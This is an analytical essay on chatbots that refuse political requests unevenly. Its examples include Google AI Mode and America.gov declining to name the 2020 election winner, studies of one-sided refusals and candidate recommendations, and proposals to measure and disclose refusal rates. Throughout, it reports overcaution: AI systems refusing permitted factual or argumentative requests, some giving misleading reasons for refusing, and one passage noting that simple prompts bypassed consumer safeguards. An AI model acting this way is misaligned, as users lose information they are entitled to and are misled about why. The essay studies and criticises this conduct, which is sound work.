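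On 28 October 2026, less than a week before the midterm elections, TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) found that Gemini now names Biden as the winner of the 2020 election. But AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, referred TheWrap to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) describes screenshots in which AI Mode named Trump as the winner in 2016 but sent the user to official records for 2020. Anyone who saw the screenshots could easily conclude that Google was protecting Trump.

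Wider testing made that less clear. UA.News' *Google AI Mode in the US avoided answering about the 2020 election* summarises tests by Ars Technica. The outlet's journalist also got links instead of a name for 2012, which Barack Obama won, and 2024, which Trump won. The journalist's colleagues got direct answers for different sets of years. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'*, asking again sometimes produced the winner's name, and AI Mode answered directly when the reporters connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada.

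Google blamed a technical gap, saying that its systems check recent election results against news reports or Associated Press data and older ones against historical records. This could explain why questions about some years failed, but it doesn't obviously explain why users abroad got direct answers. The fault appeared to be gone by 29 October, and no evidence of political interference has emerged. However, as Molloy (2026) points out in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, nobody outside Google can check its explanation.

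When the US government's chatbot, America.gov, launched on 29 September 2026, it named Biden as the winner of the 2020 election and cited the National Archives. TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that it stopped doing so while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, and replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It also began to refuse questions about whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump* quotes its reply the next day to a question about fraud in 2020: "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

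That wording is more misleading than Gemini's in 2024. Who won an election is a matter of record, and a chatbot that calls it political commentary implies that the answer depends on one's politics.

The reason for the change is uncertain. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) ran under a headline that attributed the change to the White House, while NDTV's report describes the cause as unclear. America.gov still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, so it wasn't refusing everything that might embarrass him. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found on 30 September that some users got answers and others were refused. By late October, according to UA.News, America.gov was again naming the winners of recent elections, as were Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude.

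### Unequal harm

Two requests can also differ in the harm they are likely to cause, even if both replies would be accurate. A truthful list of reasons to stop taking blood pressure tablets is more likely to put somebody in hospital than a truthful list of reasons to keep taking them, so a chatbot might fairly treat the two requests differently. It could also reduce the risk without refusing, by describing the side effects and telling the user to see a doctor before stopping.

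Refusing one claim and granting its counterclaim is justified when arguing for the first would make a specific injury noticeably more likely than arguing for the second, and refusing would reduce that risk. The asker or someone else must also really face the risk. In the Oversight Board's tests, models mentioned the danger of breaking Thai or Saudi law to a user in Australia, which does not meet this condition.

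In politics, though, people on each side usually think the other side's arguments are harmful. Opponents of abortion believe that arguments for legal access lead to the loss of unborn lives, and supporters believe that arguments for a ban endanger women. If a developer refuses one set of arguments because of what would happen if voters accepted them, it has taken a side. An exception for harm is safer if it excludes harm that would result only from people changing their minds about policy. It would still cover threats, harassment, fraud and dangerous instructions, which can hurt people without persuading anyone.

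### Implausible scenarios

A model may also treat two requests differently because it assesses one as implausible. *Poli-Bias*, published in August 2026, tested seven models on imaginary violations of international law. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building in 2028 to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. The mirror version swaps the two countries and changes nothing else. The researchers asked the models to classify such acts legally, rate their severity or make the best legal case for one of the two countries.

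The table shows how often each model fully refused only one version of a pair, and how often it rejected the premise of only one. Rejecting the premise means objecting, for example, that the events never happened or that one of the countries isn't a state. The figures cover 600 pairs per model, all about real countries in conflict or tension with each other.

| Model | Refused only one version | Rejected the premise of only one version |
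|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 18.0% | 22.3% |

The researchers attribute part of this unequal treatment to what they call the "accuracy channel". A model that has learned how two countries behave towards each other may rate one claim as plausible and its counterclaim as implausible. It then corrects or refuses only the implausible one.

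Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers told the models to assume the stated facts were accurate, both Qwen models and MiniMax treated the two versions more evenly. When they moved the scenarios to 2023, a year the training data covered, Qwen3.5-122B rejected one premise but not the other in 27.8 percent of pairs, up from 22.3 percent. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by having people rate how plausible each version is.

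Implausibility is a good reason to refuse a request that requires the model to present something as fact, as a news report of the bombing would. If a request only asks what would follow from certain facts, those facts don't need to be plausible. The main scenarios take place in 2028, so neither version had happened, and a law student can analyse an unlikely case as well as a likely one.

The researchers don't think their explanation makes the difference harmless, since someone who asks about one version still gets a different analysis from someone who asks about the other. They suggest training models to analyse hypothetical cases on their own terms. Which claims a model treats as plausible may also depend on whose account of the world it was trained on. On a 15-point scale of unequal treatment, the two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 1.6 and 2.4 points worse on pairs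 involving China than on other pairs. No other model's gap exceeded 0.55 points. The scale also counts differences in wording and argument, so the gap doesn't reflect refusals alone.

### A test for unequal pairs

An auditor who finds that a chatbot has refused only one of two matching requests can ask three questions:

1. What difference between the requests, apart from the side they take, would justify refusing only one?
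2. Does the chatbot respond to that difference in the same way elsewhere, including where this would hurt the other side?
3. Does the chatbot tell the user the real reason?

A refusal that fails the first question is unjustified even if the chatbot is honest about its reason. For example, a chatbot that openly declined to write slogans for only one party would still be treating that party unfairly.

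In a value dispute such as assisted dying, a chatbot might write a speech against legalisation but refuse to write one in favour, explaining that it can't promote suicide. This unequal treatment fails all three questions. The chatbot cites a risk of harm, but a speech to a legislature about changing the law gives nobody a method or encouragement to die. If the person asking seems to be thinking of suicide, the chatbot should respond to that whichever speech she wants. The refusal also looks inconsistent if the same chatbot will write a speech for the right to refuse life-saving treatment. The chatbot's explanation is misleading because it describes a political opinion as a danger.

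Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is an open empirical question. Suppose a chatbot, to avoid misinformation, will argue that it doesn't but won't argue that it does. In Koehler's table, 38 percent of the economists agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make jobs noticeably harder to find and 36 percent disagreed, so expert opinion doesn't justify refusing either side. Newer research might have shifted the balance, but it would justify a refusal only if it settled the question. Until then, the chatbot can argue whichever side the user requests and mention that economists disagree. It should still refuse to present a false statistic as true, whichever side the statistic supports.

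The two news articles about the 2020 election concern a settled result. A chatbot that agrees to report that Biden won but refuses to report that Trump did passes the first question, because only Biden's victory was certified, a difference unrelated to party. To pass the second, it must also refuse to report that Hillary Clinton won in 2016. The third depends on the wording of the refusal. "I can't discuss elections" would be false, since the chatbot has just written about one. It could instead reply that Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, and offer to go through the main claims of fraud and what investigators found. It should still help with a novel in which Trump won in 2020 or Clinton won in 2016.

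## Ways to keep refusals from misleading

If a chatbot refuses one side more often than the other, its developer can close the gap by having it refuse both sides or answer both. The developer can also tell users about the gap so that they can correct for it. To do any of this reliably, the developer first needs to measure what the chatbot refuses.

### Refusing the whole topic

A company can avoid unequal refusals on a subject by having its chatbot refuse every request about it. The CIA applied the same idea in 1975, when a journalist asked for records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship that had secretly raised part of a Soviet submarine. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, and people now call this kind of reply "Glomarising".

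Yudkowsky discusses refusing to answer in his 2018 essay *Meta-Honesty*, about hard cases for people who try not to lie. Refusing conceals the truth only if the speaker also refuses when she has nothing to hide. If she says "no" whenever the truth is no, and "I won't say" whenever it is yes, everyone will soon understand that "I won't say" means yes. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any election follows the same principle. Like the database auditor that decides whether to answer without looking at the secret numbers, it reveals nothing about the answer when it refuses. But it must also refuse harmless questions, which is why Gemini wouldn't name the winner of the 2020 election.

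Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no system can be perfectly neutral, and propose eight techniques for coming close. These include refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views and telling users about a system's leanings. Refusal can't be perfectly neutral because somebody has to decide which questions belong to the topic. Suppose a town is debating whether to close its high street to cars, and the council's chatbot refuses every question that mentions the street. The rule is the same for both sides, but supporters can still ask, without naming the street, whether exhaust fumes make asthma worse, while opponents who ask how shops on the high street would cope without parking get no answer.

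A chatbot that refuses evenly can also show a preference in less direct answers. In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked AI models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races for Congress and governor. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok both declined to recommend anyone. Parikh's team then asked the same companies' models through the developer interface, which other businesses use to build products, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent.

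OpenAI replied that people don't experience this when they use ChatGPT, which is true if they ask the question directly. But Parikh said simple prompts could get around the consumer apps' safeguards and produced much the same recommendations. He was also concerned about more general conversations, because the models searched for different things before answering. OpenAI's model searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion and for Democratic candidates, sometimes overlooking their Republican opponents. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. If ChatGPT searches the same way when a voter asks it to compare two candidates, the comparison will be lopsided, and the voter may trust it more because ChatGPT won't endorse anyone. The reported results cover recommendations rather than comparisons, so they show only that this could happen.

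A safeguard for questions about candidates' policy positions would matter more than the refusal to endorse, because more people ask those questions than ask whom to choose. IBTimes UK cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of US adults had used chatbots for election information. Of those, 76 percent wanted candidates' policy positions and 40 percent wanted help choosing.

Parikh also tested 30 races with internet search switched off. OpenAI's model still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. The sample is small, but it suggests that Grok's preference for Republicans comes from what it searches for and reads, so changing its refusal rule would not remove the preference.

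Companies also find it hard to keep a whole topic closed. On 10 September 2026, Jornal Já told Brazilian readers in *Eleições 2026* (2026) that Google was blocking Gemini's answers about elections, candidates and the electoral calendar, and quoted Google as saying it had done so worldwide. The same day, Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that Gemini was starting to answer questions about the US midterms. Jornal Já may have been repeating an older statement. If both reports were right, a rule meant to apply evenly had become selective by country, because Gemini was answering Americans' election questions while still refusing Brazilians'.

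The general trend is towards answering. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares the leading companies' rules and separates questions about how to vote from questions about results, questions about candidates and requests for campaign material. A company may answer one kind, send users elsewhere for another and refuse a third. For example, Anthropic shows a banner directing users to TurboVote, a voting guide from the nonprofit Democracy Works. The banner appears in addition to Claude's normal answer, according to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026).

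A referral helps the user more than a bare refusal if the other source has what she wants. An election office can tell her when to register, but it won't tell her which candidate's housing plan is better. In a February 2026 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 39 percent of US voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. If the chatbots refused them all equally, the refusals wouldn't mislead any of them, but many would be left without the information they wanted.

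### Answering both sides

Answering both sides also removes the unequal refusals, and it gives people the arguments they would otherwise miss. One way to get there is the consistency training that Phan and colleagues described in May 2026. They wanted a model that helps both sides equally and doesn't quietly slant its wording. They worked with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, in these steps:

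1. They wrote about 500 prompts to train helpfulness and about 500 to train balance.
2. For each topic in the balance set, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning reply and one right-leaning reply as reference points.
3. Qwen answered the prompts, and Gemini graded the answers. On helpfulness prompts, the grade ran from 0 for a refusal or extreme hedging to 5 for a direct and thoughtful answer. On balance prompts, it ran from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and an answer midway between the two reference replies earned the most. Gemini also graded how helpful these answers were.
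4. A training algorithm adjusted Qwen so that answers with higher rewards became more likely.

The reward on a balance prompt was the balance score multiplied by the helpfulness score, which keeps a model from earning a high reward by refusing. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. A refusal takes no side, so it could score 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness. Its reward would then be 0, while an answer scoring 0.5 on both would get 0.25. If the scores were added instead, the refusal and the answer would each get 1.

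Phan and colleagues say that both sets of prompts are needed. A model trained only for balance learns to hedge and refuse everyone, while one trained only for helpfulness learns to adopt whatever slant the user's request contains.

GPT-5.5, rather than the model that had trained Qwen, graded the finished model. On Phan and colleagues' prompts, the helpfulness score rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent and the score for balanced wording from 20.9 to 61.5 percent. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which use quite different templates, even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent. Across all 1,350 pairs, that would reduce the uneven ones from about 243 to 27.

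A model can raise its even-handedness score by refusing both requests, but the high helpfulness score makes that explanation unlikely here. Phan and colleagues also tried the simpler method of giving Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness. The answers became more balanced in wording and less helpful at about the same rate, so the instructions seem to have made Claude more cautious with everyone.

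The method can go wrong on settled questions. The helpfulness grade is based on each answer separately, without comparing the two sides, so the training closes the gap by discouraging refusals in general. If a developer included a request for a news report saying Trump won the 2020 election, the training would reward the model for writing it. The balance grade would cause a different problem by rewarding a midpoint between a true claim and its denial, which is false balance. Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions alone, but this depends on someone keeping those subjects out of the training prompts.

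They also warn that the model will inherit any slant in the reference replies, and that their topics come from American and Western politics. All the prompts were single exchanges, so the results provide little evidence about the kind of differences between askers that Timoneda found in longer conversations.

#### More answers, more errors

A chatbot that answers more questions also has more chances to be wrong. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the claims in 18 percent of replies and gave no answer in 31 percent. In August 2025, they repeated the claims in 35 percent of replies and always answered.

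The comparison is a weaker argument for refusing than it looks, because debunkings also rose, from 51 to 65 percent of replies. Of the 31 percentage points that had been non-answers, about 17 went to repeating falsehoods and 14 to correcting them. The chatbots also became less accurate when they did answer, repeating the falsehood in 26 percent of their answers in 2024 and 35 percent a year later. More answering therefore explains only part of the increase in repeated falsehoods.

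Audits from 2026 show the errors continue. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Mode. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9 percent could have made someone miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated on one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT's on one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the study used the developer interface, but the researchers found comparable results on the web version.

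Other studies give higher figures, partly because they count different things. Nix reports that nearly a third of the voting answers in another study were incomplete or outdated. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

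These errors are a good reason to send people to an official source for registration deadlines, because a mistake can keep someone from voting and the right answer is easy to find there. They are a weaker reason to refuse to give one side's arguments about rent control, because no official source provides them. A chatbot that is unreliable on a subject should be about equally unreliable for both sides, but it may not be. In Forum AI's study, the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. A developer whose chatbot answers for both sides still has to check that the answers are equally good.

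### Telling users the rule

If a company can't or won't close the gap, it can tell users about it, so the premise that they don't know the refusal rule no longer holds. The Oversight Board recommends that companies give users a clear, specific notice whenever a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure leads to a refusal or influences an answer, and that the notice name the country and the restriction. The Board also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests and to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law.

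Social media offers a precedent. At the Oversight Board's urging, Meta began in 2024 to tell users why it had removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal. But Meta knows when it has received a government request, whereas an AI developer may not know why its model learned to avoid discussing the Thai king.

#### Why the chatbot can't explain itself

Letting a chatbot explain its own refusals can mislead users, because the model writes explanations as it writes everything else, by producing text that suits the conversation. The model may never have received the request if a separate filter blocked it, and it may have no written rule to draw on if the refusal came from training.

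According to UA.News, Google's AI Mode cited strict safety filters for recent elections and current politicians as the reason it refused to name some election winners. That doesn't explain why it withheld the 2012 winner but named Trump for 2016, and Google itself blamed a technical gap.

Google's search AI also changed its format partway through a study of voter information. From about 2 February 2026, it replaced its written summaries with lists of links, more noticeably for elections than for other subjects. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that, when asked why, the system answered that the change would improve accuracy and make AI search easier to earn money from. Both reasons sound plausible, but users can't check either.

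Even an accurate reason for a refusal may not tell the user what she needs to know. The Oversight Board quotes a response in which Claude Opus 4 refused to write a protest flyer, partly on the grounds that the flyer could be inflammatory and that Claude couldn't control how people used it. Both reasons are true of a flyer against any government, so the user can't tell whether Claude would have written the flyer if she had named a different one.

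Notices should therefore come from the software around the model. A filter can record which rule it applied and show a fixed message naming that rule. For refusals learned in training, the company can't name a rule, but it can report how the model behaved in tests. A notice might say that the model refused 10 percent of requests for arguments in favour of rent control and 30 percent of requests for arguments against it.

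A careful reader could use these figures to correct for refusals. Suppose she asks for equal numbers of different arguments for and against rent control, and receives 9 for and 7 against. She can divide each count by the share of requests that the model usually grants on that side. That gives 9 ÷ 0.9 and 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 on each side, so the difference between the counts is no evidence that the case for rent control is stronger. She couldn't make this correction if she had only a vague notice that the model "may decline some political requests".

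#### Who would correct

Most people won't do the division. Even Enke's participants, who knew the exact selection rule, often ignored the missing numbers. The one-line hint helped many of them, so a short notice beside each refusal would probably help more than a page of statistics on the company's website.

Belshaw, in *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT*, describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher and others in which Democrats used models with a Republican bias. They became much more likely to take Republican positions, especially if nobody had told them about the bias. This suggests that a warning weakens a biased chatbot's influence without removing it. However, a user can at least examine a biased answer for slant, which she can't do with an argument that the chatbot never gave her.

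Notices also reach only the people who use the chatbot. A sign on the uneven librarian's desk wouldn't have helped the people at the town meeting who had never been to the library. A notice can make a user less sure of a one-sided picture, but it doesn't supply the missing arguments. A company that could measure the gap well enough to describe it could often close it instead.

### Measuring and publishing the refusals

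For each release, a company could publish how often the model refused each side on each topic, in each language and for each kind of asker. Few users will read these rates, so publishing them doesn't by itself remove any premise of the argument. But it gives the company the figures for an honest notice, and it gives journalists and rival companies a reason to complain about a gap between the rates. The table shows an invented example for a chatbot that receives 90 percent of its requests in English.

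| Language | Refused: arguments for rent control | Refused: arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 5% |
| Spanish | 4% | 15% |
| All requests | 4% | 6% |

Spanish speakers who ask for arguments against rent control are refused nearly four times as often as those who ask for arguments in favour. The total in the bottom row doesn't show this difference, and the gap there looks so small that it might not seem worth fixing.

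Outside groups already do some of this work. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tests the standard consumer models of six developers with questions about voting and disputed election claims, and compares the Spanish and English replies. But the company has records of what people actually ask, which outside groups lack, so it can give more weight to the subjects that come up most.

The main difficulty in comparing refusal rates is the number of prompts required. It takes about 430 prompts per side to tell a refusal rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent. Testing both sides of a single subject in six languages, with five kinds of asker, means 30 combinations and about 25,800 prompts. A computer can easily send that many, but another model has to sort the replies, and models sometimes confuse partial refusals with full answers.

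With so many comparisons, chance can also produce gaps. If each of the 30 has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, there is a 79 percent chance of at least one even when the model treats everybody alike. The company should test any gap again with new prompts before announcing or dismissing it. It also shouldn't train the model on its test prompts, because the model could learn to answer those and still refuse similar requests. An outside auditor can guard against this by keeping some prompts secret.

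Auditors need to test each product that people use, not just the model before release, and to test again when the company changes its filters or instructions. The Convovo study found opposite behaviour in the consumer apps and the developer interface, and Google changed its search AI's format between releases.

### What current rules require

Most of the main rules that companies and governments have written on honesty and political bias apply to single replies. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change what users understand. They also forbid steering users towards an agenda, for example by leaving out certain viewpoints or refusing to engage with controversial topics. This comes close to describing selective refusal, but a model can't see its conversations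 with other users, so only OpenAI can check whether it helps one side's supporters and refuses the other's.

Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and should be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold. When it declines a request, it should say so instead of quietly delivering something worse, although it needn't always give a reason. One passage concerns patterns across replies: Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. That could reduce differences in how it treats people who send the same message. It would do less to reduce differences in how it treats opposing sides of an issue, because those show up only when somebody sends the opposite message.

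President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as the order is quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. A refusal states nothing false about the subject, so a model that refuses selectively could still meet the truthfulness requirement. The neutrality requirement could apply to a pattern of refusals, but it only bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments that the user neither asked for nor can readily find out about.

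The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies must obtain the seller's acceptable use policy, a description of the model or system, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. A seller could include refusal rates for each political side in the description, but the minimum requirements don't include them. User reports are a poor substitute for these rates because each report concerns a single refusal, and a user who got an answer to the matching question from the other side has no reason to complain.

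In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy that would reach beyond government purchases. Companies that steer their chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" might be committing consumer fraud, The New Republic reports. A company could steer a chatbot through refusals as well as answers, so the proposal could apply to a pattern of refusals. But the word "objectives" again suggests intent. If Alexa's split replies came from a missing override, a duty to test matching requests before an election would have covered them, but neither the executive order's ban on intentional bias nor the FTC's proposal clearly would have.
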